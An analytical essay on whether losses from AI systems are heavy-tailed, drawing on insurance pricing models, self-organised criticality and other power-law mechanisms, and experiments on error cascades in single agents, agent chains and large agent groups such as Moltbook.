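Insurers keep better records of losses than journalists do because they have to pay for them, but they have paid for few AI losses so far. Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Risk Is Rising Fast* reports that AI rose from tenth to second among business risks in the Allianz Risk Barometer between 2025 and 2026, while the number of clearly confirmed AI losses stayed limited. ANZIIF, an insurance institute in Australia and New Zealand, reports that the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members' opinions in mid-2025 because credible claims data didn't exist.

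Against this background, Trout and colleagues see "signs of thickening tails". Besides the wrongful-death cases, they cite Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that is suing Google, alleging that false statements in Google's AI search results lost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They say losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done to control the largest risks, partly because so many customers depend on the same few model providers. They haven't measured a tail, and their examples are a selection of notable cases involving products built on language models. Severe AI incidents also occurred before the refund-policy case of 2022. The AI Incident Database includes one from 2018 whose victims included aeroplane passengers and crew, and the MIT tracker rates it at level 4 for physical harm.

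In the same report, an index of incidents involving the most advanced AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Even if the rate did fall, that is compatible with a heavy tail, because α would stay the same if developers prevented 80% of incidents of every size.

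Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, try to price insurance for AI agents without any claims history, since none yet exists. They start from a log of the agent's actions, such as reading a file or deleting a database, and score each action by how irreversible it is and how much it could affect. The expected payout for a task is

L = p · v · (1 − ρ) · E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)],

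where p is the chance of a claim, v is a discount for how clearly the loss can be traced to the agent, and ρ is the share that the customer bears. S is the size of the loss, D the deductible and C the most that the policy pays. The shape of the tail depends on S, and they take S from scenarios.

In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks, charging every customer of a product the same price gave an average pricing error of $17,700, and this method cut it to $569. On the logs of 1,000 real coding tasks, intervening before risky actions reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The actions in those logs are real, but the dollar amounts are assumptions. The results suggest that logs can help tell risky tasks from safe ones if the assumed losses are about right, but they can't show how heavy the tail is.

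Xu and colleagues also model a faulty update that affects every customer at once. Suppose that in one year out of 100 such an update raises the average loss per policy from $100 to $10,000. Selling more policies evens out the ordinary losses, but the standard deviation of the average loss never falls below about $985 per policy, almost five times the expected loss of $199. This is why insurers worry about shared models. How much they should worry depends on how often such updates happen, which nobody has the data to estimate.

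*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) assumes a heavy tail more directly. It starts with data on similar machines without AI, then assumes that a small fraction of failures come from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose the fraction and the heaviness of the tail, to be revised as real failures accumulate. This is a reasonable way to set a price when there is no data, but citing the result as evidence that AI failures are heavy-tailed would be circular. *R-BED* is stricter and recommends reporting no tail figure without a defensible loss distribution.

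### The data a proper test would need

A proper test needs the size of every incident above some threshold, in units that can be added up, such as dollars, deaths or hours. Records of language-model service outages already include durations, but outages are only one kind of failure. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that published counts of AI incidents, including the Stanford AI Index's figure of 362 for 2025, are far too low, partly because legal thresholds for reporting are high. A high threshold matters much less for estimating α, provided that it is sharp and companies report everything above it.

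Each entry should also list the individual crashes, victims or accounts, along with the fault or operation that connects them. Analysts could then count the losses separately or combine them by fault or operation, and see how much α changes. They would also need to know how many people were using the system, because that limits how many a fault can harm. They could run the test with and without uncertain cases such as Minab.

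The AI Incident Database also has too few incidents. By the previous section's estimate, telling a power law from a lognormal takes about 1,000 tail events, or 10,000 incidents if the tail is the largest tenth. The database has recently grown by about 60 incidents a month, so even if every entry included a size, it would take roughly 11 more years to collect enough. The OECD's monitor already has enough events, but it doesn't record their sizes.

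Mandatory reports could fill part of the gap. California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions, and it also publishes the miles driven, so Abraham and colleagues use its records to check the news-based ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on similar schemes in nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents, and insurers to pool their private records. They base this on a project that has collected malpractice claims against American anaesthetists for decades. Its records were detailed enough to show that the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% in the 1970s to 32% in the 1990s.

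Pooled claims would still leave out some of the largest losses. A policy pays only up to its limit, so the records would need to include the full loss, not just the payment. Many insurers are now excluding AI from their ordinary policies, and Trout and colleagues advise them to exclude, for now, losses caused by the failure of a model provider. Those failures are the most likely to hit thousands of companies at once, and claims records will not include them if no policy covers them.

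## Mechanisms that produce failures of every size

Because there is so little data on losses, the belief that AI failures are heavy-tailed rests mostly on ideas about how failures grow. The best known is self-organised criticality, the tendency of some slowly loaded systems to move by themselves to a state where a small trigger can start a cascade of any size, in which one part's breakdown causes others to break down. Other mechanisms also produce heavy tails, and they don't all call for the same fix.

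### The sandpile

The physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced self-organised criticality in 1987 with a computer model of a sandpile. It has four rules:

1. The pile is a square grid, and a cell is stable while it holds three grains or fewer.
2. The program drops one grain on a random cell.
3. A cell with four or more grains topples. It loses four grains, and each of its neighbours gains one. Grains that fall off the edge of the grid disappear.
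4. Toppling continues until every cell is stable, and only then does the next grain fall.

The first grid below shows a small pile just after a grain has landed on the centre cell, which already held three.

```
1 3 2       1 4 2       3 0 3
3 4 1   →   4 0 2   →   0 2 2
0 2 3       0 3 3       1 3 3
```

The centre topples, which brings the cells above it and to its left up to four grains. Those two topple as well, each losing one grain over the edge, and the pile comes to rest. Three cells toppled, so the avalanche has a size of three. If the grain had landed one cell to the right, nothing would have toppled. If every cell had held three grains beforehand, the same grain on the centre would have caused ten topplings across the whole grid. The grains are identical, so the size of an avalanche depends on where a grain lands and how the rest of the pile is loaded.

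Without anyone setting the load, the pile settles at the point where one grain leaves, on average, for each one added. Grains accumulate on a nearly empty grid because avalanches are too small to reach the edge, while on an overloaded grid avalanches carry off more grains than arrive. Grains move in random directions and can leave only at the edge, so on a grid ten times as wide the average avalanche has to be about 100 times as large. If grains can also vanish in the middle of the pile, the criticality breaks down, according to *Emergence and complexity in theoretical models of self-organized criticality* (2017).

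Many cells in a critical pile can take another grain without toppling. *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015) points out that the average cell in a large critical pile holds 2.125 grains, and a cell can safely hold three. An inspector who checked the cells one at a time could therefore miss the danger.

Self-organised criticality therefore needs loading that is slow compared with the avalanches, thresholds, a way for failures to spread, and a feedback that returns the system to the critical state. *Testing self-organized criticality by induced seismicity* describes the Earth's crust as perhaps the best natural example. Tectonic plates move centimetres a year, while rock slips at metres a second in an earthquake, roughly three billion times faster.

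Physicists disagree about whether the feedback comes automatically with the other three. Watkins and colleagues hypothesise that it does. *Self-organized criticality due to a separation of energy scales* argues that slow loading and fast avalanches aren't always enough. Most of the models it lists have a further ingredient, such as the conservation of grains in the sandpile, but a model of evolution needs only the slow loading. *Paths to Self-Organized Criticality* rejects the idea that such systems tune themselves. It argues that the modeller has tied the loading to the activity, for example by adding no grain until all toppling has stopped. Anyone who applies the theory to a real system has to find out what ties the loading to the activity there.

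### Cascades as branching processes

A simpler model shows how much the size of failures depends on the system being close to the critical state. Suppose 20 other programs read the output of each program in a network, and each has a 4.75% chance of copying an error and passing it on. One faulty program then directly causes an average of 20 × 0.0475 = 0.95 further failures. This average is the branching ratio, σ.

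Corral and Font-Clos (2012), in *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes*, explain the mathematics with a tree of dominoes in which each falling piece may or may not knock over the next. Francis Galton and Henry Watson worked on the same problem in the 1870s to find out why notable families die out, and a century later the seismologist Michio Otsuka used it for earthquakes. If one failure causes σ failures on average, those cause σ² and the next generation has σ³. When σ is below 1, the average cascade has a total size of

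1 + σ + σ² + σ³ + … = 1/(1 − σ).

To get the whole distribution, suppose the number of failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent rare events. The chance that a cascade has exactly n failures is then

P(X = n) = e^(−σn) (σn)^(n−1) / n!

For large n this is close to n^(−3/2) · e^(−n/c) / (σ√(2π)), where 1/c = σ − 1 − ln σ. The first factor is a power law with a density exponent of 1.5, so α is 0.5. The second is an exponential that cuts off the power law at sizes around c. At σ = 1 the cutoff disappears and the mean is infinite.

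| σ | Mean size | Cutoff size, c | Chance of more than 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 5 | practically zero |
| 0.90 | 10 | about 190 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.95 | 20 | about 770 | 1 in 660 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 20,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1.00 | infinite | none | 1 in 40 |

Suppose a checking step in the network of programs lowers the chance of copying an error from 4.75% to 4.5%. This reduces σ from 0.95 to 0.90, and the average cascade shrinks from 20 failures to 10. The cutoff falls about fourfold, and cascades of more than 1,000 failures become about 150 times rarer. Preventing half of the initial errors would also halve the total number of failures, but it would only halve the number of cascades of more than 1,000.

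The checking step works so well because σ was close to 1 before it was added. At σ = 0.5, copying 5% fewer errors would lower the average cascade size only from 2 failures to 1.9, and there would be no large cascades to prevent. The case for limiting spread therefore depends on σ, so experiments on error cascades in AI agents are relevant to it.

For σ above 1, *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) calculated the sizes of cascades in systems of 100,000 and 200,000 parts and found two separate groups, small and very large, with few in between. At σ = 1.1, for example, about 82% of cascades die out, and the rest grow until they start running out of parts to break. A power law over the full range of sizes needs a σ very close to 1. Corral and Font-Clos argue that this would be an unlikely coincidence unless some feedback holds the system there, as happens in self-organised criticality.

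### When load and trigger are separate

Each grain in the sandpile adds load and may also start an avalanche. If grains fell half as often, there would be half as many avalanches per day, and their sizes would stay the same. Preventing triggers would therefore reduce avalanches in proportion. Barbara Drossel and Franz Schwabl's forest-fire model separates adding load from triggering, and preventing triggers has a very different effect there.

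Each cell of a grid is empty, holds a tree or holds a burning tree. At each step, an empty cell grows a tree with probability p, and lightning ignites a tree with the much smaller probability f. Fire spreads from a burning tree to its neighbours, and burnt cells become empty. Trees are the load and lightning is the trigger. Clar, Drossel and Schwabl (1994), in *Scaling laws and simulation results for the self-organized critical forest-fire model*, derive the average size of a fire by balancing growth against burning. If a share ρ of the N cells hold trees, about p(1 − ρ)N trees grow at each step and lightning hits fρN of them. In the long run as many trees burn as grow, so the average fire burns

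(p/f) · (1 − ρ)/ρ trees.

When lightning is rare, the fraction of cells holding trees, ρ, settles near 0.41. Take a grid of a million cells where, at each step, an empty cell grows a tree with probability p = 0.0001 and lightning strikes a tree with probability f = 0.0000001. Over 1,000 steps, about 59,000 trees grow, and about 41 fires burn an average of 1,450 trees each. Halving f leaves about 20 fires that burn an average of 2,900 trees each, so the total burned hardly changes. But the cutoff of the power law rises by a factor of about 2.2, so the largest fires get larger.

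This result holds only if load builds up whether or not there are fires, and only fires can remove it. A company might meet both conditions if it lets its AI agents change more customer accounts every month and restricts them only after something goes wrong. Fixing bugs would then give the agents longer to gain access before the next incident, so that incident would affect more accounts. If the company instead set a fixed limit on access, fixing bugs would reduce harm without making the next incident larger.

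Feedback can also offset structural fixes. Clar and colleagues gave trees some immunity, so that a burning neighbour might fail to ignite them. The model's exponents didn't change as long as the immunity stayed below one half. The researchers also let fire spread diagonally, which raised each tree's neighbours from four to eight. Because the forest burned more easily, its density fell from 0.41 to 0.28. The average fire was therefore about 1.8 times as large at the same p/f. By the same reasoning, a forest that resists fire should become denser, so making each connection a little safer may achieve less than expected from a calculation with a fixed load. A wide firebreak would still limit each fire to the trees on its side of the break.

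### Other explanations for a heavy tail

Careful design can produce a power law without any critical state. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* models a forest where sparks fall mostly in one corner and a designer leaves some ground empty as firebreaks to save as many trees as possible. Firebreaks take up space, so the best design has many of them where sparks are common and few where sparks are rare. Fires are therefore frequent but small in that corner, and rare but large elsewhere.

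Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved this model exactly. In two dimensions, the best area for a patch is proportional to the chance of a spark there raised to the power −2/3, so a place where sparks are 1,000 times rarer gets a patch 100 times as large. With these patches, fire sizes have α = 1.5 for a range of spark patterns. They quote an α of about 0.5 for real forest fires, which neither this model nor the forest-fire model, with about 0.14 in two dimensions, matches. A critical branching process gives 0.5, but it leaves out the geography of a forest, and a matching exponent doesn't make it the right explanation.

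*Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) distinguishes self-organised criticality from highly optimised tolerance mainly by how each explains the largest events. In a critical system, a large cascade starts like any small one and happens to keep going. In an optimised system, a large cascade starts where the designer expected the least trouble and put the least protection. An analyst could therefore check whether rare kinds of trigger cause the largest failures. Carlson and Doyle's forest model is also very sensitive to a gap in a firebreak or a change in where sparks fall. If sparks start to fall evenly across the forest, large fires become more common than small ones.

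AI developers may create this pattern when they test a product mainly on common requests and put few limits on what it does with unusual ones. Repairing gaps in existing safeguards would help, and so would adding limits where failures are rare but could be large. Newman and colleagues found that such caution can reduce average performance only slightly. When they made the designer averse to large losses, the share of the forest that survived fell only from 90.4% to 88.8% even in the most cautious case, and fires that destroy everything disappeared. They note that the reduction could be larger in other models. It could also be harder to get anyone to accept it when there is no single designer. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) models many self-interested players making their own decisions, which is closer to a market in which hundreds of companies deploy AI.

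Harm can also grow by a percentage at a time. Suppose a faulty program corrupts records, the damage grows at a rate g, and someone finds and stops it at a constant rate k. The damage after time t is x₀e^(gt), and the chance that nobody has stopped it by then is e^(−kt). Eliminating t gives

P(X > x) = (x₀/x)^(k/g),

a power law with α = k/g. If the damage grows at 10% an hour and staff have a 12% chance per hour of catching it, α is 1.2 and the largest 1% of incidents cause 46% of the loss. Doubling the rate of detection raises α to 2.4 and lowers that share to 7%. (If all failures last about equally long but grow by varying percentages, their sizes come out roughly lognormal instead.) Records of when each failure began, how fast it grew and when it ended would test this explanation. The remedy is faster detection and a reliable way to shut the program down, which counts as a structural fix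 because it limits any failure that grows in this way.

Heavy tails can arise without any growth if some systems have far more users than others. When a defect affects everyone who uses a product, the distribution of incident sizes follows the distribution of user numbers. Some researchers similarly explain the sizes of blackouts by the sizes of cities. Carlson and Doyle cite a report that attributes rising economic losses from natural disasters to the concentration of people and buildings in dangerous places. An analyst could test this explanation by dividing the harm from each incident by the number of people exposed. If the heavy tail disappears, unequal exposure was probably responsible.

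Moving users to a wider range of suppliers would reduce this kind of tail. But trigger-level fixes can also work very well, because the largest products can be identified in advance. If products fail equally often and their user numbers have α = 1.2, the largest 1% of products account for about 46% of the harm. Halving those products' failures would cut total harm by about 23% without changing how anything connects.

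In Perrier's model of AI risk, some quantity, such as the computing power behind a system or the intensity of attacks on it, varies at random. Harm is zero until the quantity crosses a threshold, where the system jumps to a new state. The tail depends on what happens just beyond the threshold. If the loss is proportional to 1/d^m, where d is the distance past the threshold, the narrowest crossings do the most damage, and the chance of a loss above y falls as y^(−1/m). This is a power law with α = 1/m. The only other requirement is that the quantity has a reasonable chance of landing just past the threshold.

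Perrier's main theorem assumes that extreme losses come from such narrow crossings, but in the worked example the jump grows as √d, so a large loss needs a large overshoot. If the loss is proportional to the jump and the quantity follows a bell curve, the tail is thinner than an exponential. A heavy-tailed loss would then require a heavy-tailed quantity. Perrier does not say which quantity matters, but recommends finding it, monitoring it and keeping it well away from the threshold. Evidence for this mechanism would be a record in which large losses occur only when some measured quantity is above a particular value.

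| Mechanism | Why a few failures are large | What data would tell it apart | Fix it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-organised criticality | Load builds up until cascades release it | Load returns to the same level after a disturbance, with σ near 1 | Limit the load or divide the system |
| Highly optimised tolerance | Designers protect least against rare triggers | Rare kinds of trigger cause the largest failures | Repair gaps in safeguards and add limits where failures are rare |
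| Multiplicative growth | Harm grows by a percentage until someone stops it | Harm rises exponentially with time to detection | Detect and stop failures faster |
| Unequal exposure | A few systems have most of the users | Harm per exposed user has a thin tail | Spread users out, or fix triggers in the largest systems first |
| Sudden transition | A quantity crosses a threshold | Large losses occur only above one value of it | Keep a safety margin |

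These mechanisms can also combine. A widely used AI model might have a defect that corrupts more records every hour. The size of the loss would then depend on both the number of users and the time to detection. We can't separate these two effects by estimating α, because either could produce almost any exponent.

### Whether AI deployment could be self-organised critical

Slow loading is the easiest requirement for AI to meet. Companies add agents, permissions and connections over weeks or months, while a bad instruction can pass between programs in seconds. But some AI failures are slow. A biased screening tool may reject applicants for years before anyone notices, and the company may meanwhile change the system repeatedly.

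Many parts of AI systems also have thresholds. A server works normally until requests exceed its capacity, and a human reviewer can check only so many decisions a day. The threshold is less clear for wrong answers, because an error can be slight and the next program may correct it. Whether failures spread depends on the product. Agents that act on each other's output can pass errors along, but when a chatbot gives one customer the wrong opening hours, no other program uses that answer.

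The feedback is the hardest requirement. In *moloch and the sandpile catastrophe*, a post about food supply and trade, Eric Raymond argues that the pursuit of efficiency drives complex systems towards this state. He wrote in the comments that this happens because investors treat reserves as waste, so competition removes them. One of his examples is the car industry, which let its chip contracts lapse during the 2020 slump and then couldn't get enough chips when demand returned. Competition could remove human checks on AI in the same way. A company whose agent has made no serious mistakes for six months may stop paying people to check its work, and its competitors may have to do the same to match its prices.

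This explains why safety margins shrink, but self-organised criticality also needs something that restores them. If margins only shrank, σ would pass 1, and failures would be either small or enormous. Large failures sometimes make companies more careful, but the response would have to be about the right size to keep a company near the critical state. A company that bans agents after one bad incident ends up far below that state, and one that changes nothing keeps moving past it.

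But the theory has been hard to confirm even in fields with far more data. Watkins and colleagues, who defend it, say there is no unambiguous evidence for its core claim outside computer models. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* says it isn't clear how a power grid would drive itself to the critical point. In one real grid, *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) measured a branching ratio of only 0.28 for line outages. If the ratio were always that low, cascades would average only about 1.4 outages, including the initial one. But 0.28 is an average, and the ratio could have been much higher on days when the grid was under strain.

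AI systems also differ from a sandpile in ways that make the theory less likely to apply. Engineers add limits on spending, access and retries, whereas no one designs how the grains are arranged. A model provider can also change the software of thousands of companies overnight. If that update is faulty, they all fail together without any failure spreading from one to another, so unequal exposure explains the outcome better than a cascade does.

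Researchers could test for the feedback directly instead of inferring it from a power law. *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026) recommends looking for a tendency to return to the critical state. For AI agents, researchers could record how many actions companies let the agents take without approval, and estimate σ before and after incidents. If the system is self-organised critical, σ should rise in quiet periods, fall after large failures and stay close to 1 overall. If σ settled at 0.3, cascades would stay small, and any heavy tail in the harm would need another explanation.

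## Error cascades measured in AI agents

Incident records seldom include the size of a failure, but researchers who build a task know the right answer at every step, so they can measure how wrong an agent is and for how long. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, a paper for a conference in May 2027, used such measurements to look for self-organised criticality in single agents working on long tasks. Other researchers have followed errors along chains of agents, or studied how activity spreads through groups of hundreds or thousands.

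### Avalanches inside one agent

An agent that handles returns for a shop has to keep track of which order the customer means, what the returns policy allows and what it has already changed in the database. Song and Cai call this picture of the situation the agent's world model. They use one program to infer it from the record of the task, rather than from inside the language model, and another to work out the true situation from the simulator, the database or the reference answer.

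Each picture has up to seven parts, such as progress on the task, beliefs about the surroundings and the planned next step. The error at step t is

eₜ = √(ω₁d₁² + ω₂d₂² + …),

where each d is the difference between the agent's picture and the true one for one part, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the weights ω add up to 1.

An error avalanche is an unbroken run of steps in which the error stays above a fixed threshold, and its size is the sum of the errors in that run. With a threshold of 0.3, errors of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 contain one avalanche of three steps and size 1.5. In a sandpile avalanche, one grain sets off every toppling, but the agent may have made a fresh mistake at each step of an error avalanche, so the avalanche's size doesn't give a branching ratio.

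Song and Cai used seven kinds of task. The two most relevant here are StatefulPuzzle, in which the agent moves objects between rooms and containers, and the retail part of τ-bench, which simulates a customer-service desk. The other five were airline bookings, household chores described in text, questions that need several documents, general research questions and Conway's Game of Life.

In 64-step puzzles, putting extra stress on the agent from outside sharply raised the rate of collapse. Injected stress predicted collapse with an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that a run that collapsed had a 97.9% chance of having been under more stress than a run that didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On retail tasks, where stress arose by itself, early stress predicted later errors with an AUROC of only 0.616, and task difficulty predicted them about as well.

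The gap between the two figures counts against self-organised criticality. A sandpile reaches its critical state without anyone setting the load, whereas the researchers set the load in the puzzles. Their result shows that agents fail when the load is high enough, which is also true of systems that never move towards a critical state by themselves.

### Whether the avalanches follow a power law

Song and Cai report "power-law behavior" in the paper's abstract, and part of the evidence comes from an experiment on dependency depth, roughly how many layers of earlier steps each step relies on. They compared pairs of runs and asked whether the difference between them grew exponentially or as a power of time.

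| Dependency depth | Pairs that a power law fits better | Average AIC advantage of the power law | Steps until the difference stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | −2.8 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.6 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 70% | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 67% | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 70% | 0.5 | 10.3 |

An exponential clearly fits better at depth one, and a power law fits better in most pairs from depth two onwards. But from depth two onwards, the two fits barely differ in AIC, a standard score for comparing fitted models. Statisticians usually treat an AIC difference below about 2 as too small to choose between models. The curves also flatten after 7 to 12 steps, so each fit covers only about one power of ten. Most importantly, this power law describes how a difference grows over time, not how often large avalanches occur, so it gives no estimate of α.

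The avalanche sizes on the retail tasks are more relevant. Song and Cai fitted them with the methods of Clauset and colleagues, and both a lognormal and a truncated power law fit better than a pure power law. They also tried two simpler models. One, in which errors strike each step independently, matched the average error rate but produced too few long bursts. The other, in which the agent switches between being right and being wrong with fixed probabilities, explained more of the clustering. In that model, if the agent recovers with probability r at each step, the chance that an avalanche lasts more than n steps is (1 − r)ⁿ. This tail is exponential, so the part of the pattern that comes from simple persistence requires neither a power law nor a critical state.

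The largest avalanche in the puzzles grew from 7 to 490 as the researchers made the tasks longer. Critical systems produce larger avalanches when they have more room, but so do many other systems. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go wrong at any step, and once it does, its error stays close to 1 and it never recovers. Its avalanche sizes would be spread evenly up to the length of the task, with no heavy tail, yet the largest would still grow in proportion to that length.

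The length of the task also limits what the data can show about the tail. The error at one step is at most 1, so no avalanche in a 64-step task can be larger than 64. If the tail starts at a size of 5, it covers at most a factor of 13, far short of the factor of 100 to 1,000 that a meaningful power law needs. An avalanche still under way when the task ends is also recorded as smaller than it would have become. A cutoff in the fitted distribution may therefore come from the length of the task, and the data can't show what would happen in an agent that runs for months.

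Song and Cai's conclusion is more cautious than their abstract. They still see "structured critical dynamics", but write that the evidence "does not support a universal or sharply defined critical regime". The second statement fits their results better.

Agents often kept taking permitted actions after losing track of the situation, a finding that doesn't depend on any power law and may matter more for safety. Song and Cai measure this gap by subtracting the accuracy of the agent's picture of the situation from the validity of its action, which is 1 if the action was allowed and 0 if not. When agents drew intermediate conclusions on the research questions, the gap averaged 0.857, so the average accuracy of their pictures was at most 0.143. A check that only tests whether each action is allowed would miss errors like these and give them longer to do damage. In the household tasks, though,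 agents dropped incorrect beliefs quickly.

### Sudden collapse

Song and Cai's earlier *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) tests whether agents fail gradually or all at once as a task gets more complicated. In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 1,600 puzzles of up to 40 steps. It solved every puzzle with five rooms, containers and objects to track, and none with 20 or more. A finer search put the boundary at about 14.

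The boundary was at about 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama 3 70B. According to the paper's abstract, stronger models reach the boundary later, but GPT-4o mini reached it later than the larger GPT-4o. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may have quite different boundaries.

Song and Cai argue that a sharp drop in success points to a limit on how much the agent can track, because errors accumulating one by one would make success fall gradually. But accumulation can also produce a sharp drop. An agent that has to get 40 steps right in a row finishes 67% of tasks when each step succeeds 99% of the time, 13% at 95%, and 1.5% at 90%.

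Their step-by-step records are better evidence about what goes wrong. In 71% to 78% of failed runs near the boundary, the agent lost track of the situation before its first invalid action, typically two steps before. The decline looked fairly gradual. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in the puzzles, the accuracy of the agent's picture of the situation was 84% three steps before the first invalid action, then fell to 68%, 51% and 39% over the next three steps.

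They use "phase transition" only to describe the sharp drop, and don't estimate any critical exponents. The experiment measures how often tasks fail and counts every failure equally, so it can't show whether a few failures are much larger than the rest. It suggests keeping an agent's tasks well below the size at which the drop occurs.

### Errors passed from agent to agent

In a chain of agents, each can correct the errors it receives or build on them. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis and black holes. Each agent read the question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. Software split the answers into single claims and scored each claim's lack of factual support from 0 to 1.

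In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because agents sometimes removed or distorted true claims.

Some of the improvement probably came from the choice of models. GPT-5.3's average score over the whole experiment matches the first agents' average to six decimal places, and Llama 3 70B's matches the third agents' just as closely. This implies that each model always had the same place in the chain, so a better third answer might reflect a more careful model. In a separate test with the order changed, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had final scores of 0.326 and 0.338, which is still an improvement on a typical first answer, but a smaller one.

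Jamshidi and colleagues tracked unsupported claims as they passed from one agent to the next. At each step, agents corrected 35% of the claims, weakened 19%, deleted 11%, left 21% as unsupported as before and made 7% worse. Roughly 30% to 50% of errors therefore survived each step, depending on whether weakened claims count as surviving.

These figures don't show that the branching ratio, σ, is below 1 in other designs. Each answer replaced the one before it, so an error could leave at most one copy of itself. If three agents had read each answer and passed on errors at the same rate, σ would have been between 0.9 and 1.5, so errors that die out in a chain could spread in a network of the same agents.

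### Cascades in large groups

*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) reports the clearest distribution of cascade sizes. Venkatesh and Cui gave coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks to groups of 8 to 512 agents. A cascade starts with one agent's claim, and its size is the number of later events that trace back to that claim, such as an agent delegating a subtask, revising a claim, contradicting it or merging it with others.

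Of 411,300 cascades, 123,400 were in the tail, which started at eight events. This is far more data than any record of AI incidents offers. A truncated power law fitted the tail better than a lognormal or a pure power law. The density exponent was 2.22, so α is 1.22. The truncation matters because, with this many cascades in the tail, a pure power law with α = 1.22 would typically have a largest cascade of about 120,000 events, while the largest observed had 1,320.

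The distribution isn't good evidence of criticality either. Venkatesh and Cui say that coordination works "near criticality", but they don't measure the branching number, which appears only in their mathematical model. A critical branching process would give an α of 0.5. Venkatesh and Cui attribute the tail to agents preferring to work on claims that others have already discussed.

They also report that denser connections make the tail heavier, which would support the case for structural fixes. For delegation in planning tasks, α falls from 1.24 when agents work in a chain to 0.94 in a mesh. But α falls by exactly 0.30 in all 16 combinations of task and event type. Separate estimates from noisy data would normally vary, so this result needs an explanation or independent replication before anyone relies on it.

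Most events in these cascades are ordinary work. Large cascades can help solve a hard problem, but 68% of the runs with the most intense activity failed. In those runs, agents contradicted each other more and merged their results less. Venkatesh and Cui raised success rates by 2% to 12% by making agents merge their results when too many branches were open.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers data from outside the laboratory. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from its first eight months. The number of comments per post is heavy-tailed. A pure power law fitted the launch period adequately, but a lognormal or a power law with a cutoff fitted the full period better.

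They also checked the shape of the discussions. In a critical branching process, the depth and width of a discussion with n comments both grow as √n. On Moltbook, depth grew as n^0.1 and width as n^1.1, because most agents replied directly to the original post. Large discussions therefore seemed to come more from some posts being seen by many more agents than from chain reactions. However, the check excluded discussions with 100 or more comments, which hold about 62% of all comments.

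Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found even less spreading in Moltbook's first three and a half days. About 93.5% of comments received no reply, and the average depth was 1.07. If that average is taken over comments, and direct replies to a post have depth 1, each comment drew only about 0.07 replies on average. This is the nearest thing to a branching ratio from a large population of agents, but it counts replies to all comments, whether or not they contain errors.

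How far a cascade spreads can also depend on the content being shared. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post after seeing how many of their contacts had shared it. In a network where agents had two contacts on average, a post about gun rights spread abruptly to about 73% of agents from a starting group of 1.6%, while three other posts spread only gradually as the starting group grew. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it with probability 0.82 if it was the gun-rights post and at most 0.23 if it was one of the other posts.

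A cascade can grow from a very small start exactly when σ is above 1. Baumann and Starnini found that the gun-rights post came close to this threshold and the other three were far below it. The agents and their connections were the same for all four posts, so network structure alone did not determine the outcome. If the same is true of errors, filtering out the most contagious ones could prevent large cascades, even though a filter is a trigger-level fix.

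Nobody appears to have measured σ for errors in a large group of agents. *EVOMAL* (2026) comes close by defining a reproduction number for malicious skills that spread through coding agents' libraries, but its five rounds were too few to tell whether the skills would die out or take over.

In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) traced extreme events in simulations of an economy, a financial market and a social network back to the agents' actions. They re-ran each simulation many times with some actions replaced by safe ones, and estimated how much each action contributed to the event. In the economy, most of the risk had usually built up long before the event, while in the social network it appeared almost immediately before. In all three simulations, a minority of agents contributed a large share of the risk.

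That doesn't show that restricting those few agents would be better than changing the system, because the method explains an event after it has happened and doesn't show that the same agents would cause the next one. Tang and colleagues also define an event as extreme when a risk measure passes a threshold that experts chose, and they don't estimate how often events of each size occur.

### From errors to harm

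None of these experiments measures the size of an incident by the harm it causes in the world. A customer-service agent might misunderstand a complaint for 50 steps and then send the customer a $10 voucher. Another might make an error in only one step but delete the company's order database, which does far more harm even though the error avalanche is smaller.

As with news coverage, the tail of errors gives the tail of harm only if one knows how the two are related. Suppose that cascade sizes follow a power law with exponent α and that harm is proportional to size raised to the power b. Then

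P(harm > y) ∝ y^(−α/b),

so the tail exponent for harm is α/b. With Venkatesh and Cui's α of 1.22, and ignoring the cutoff, harm would have an exponent of 0.61 and an infinite mean if it grew as the square of cascade size. If it grew as the square root, the exponent would be 2.44 and the mean finite. Nobody has measured b for AI agents.

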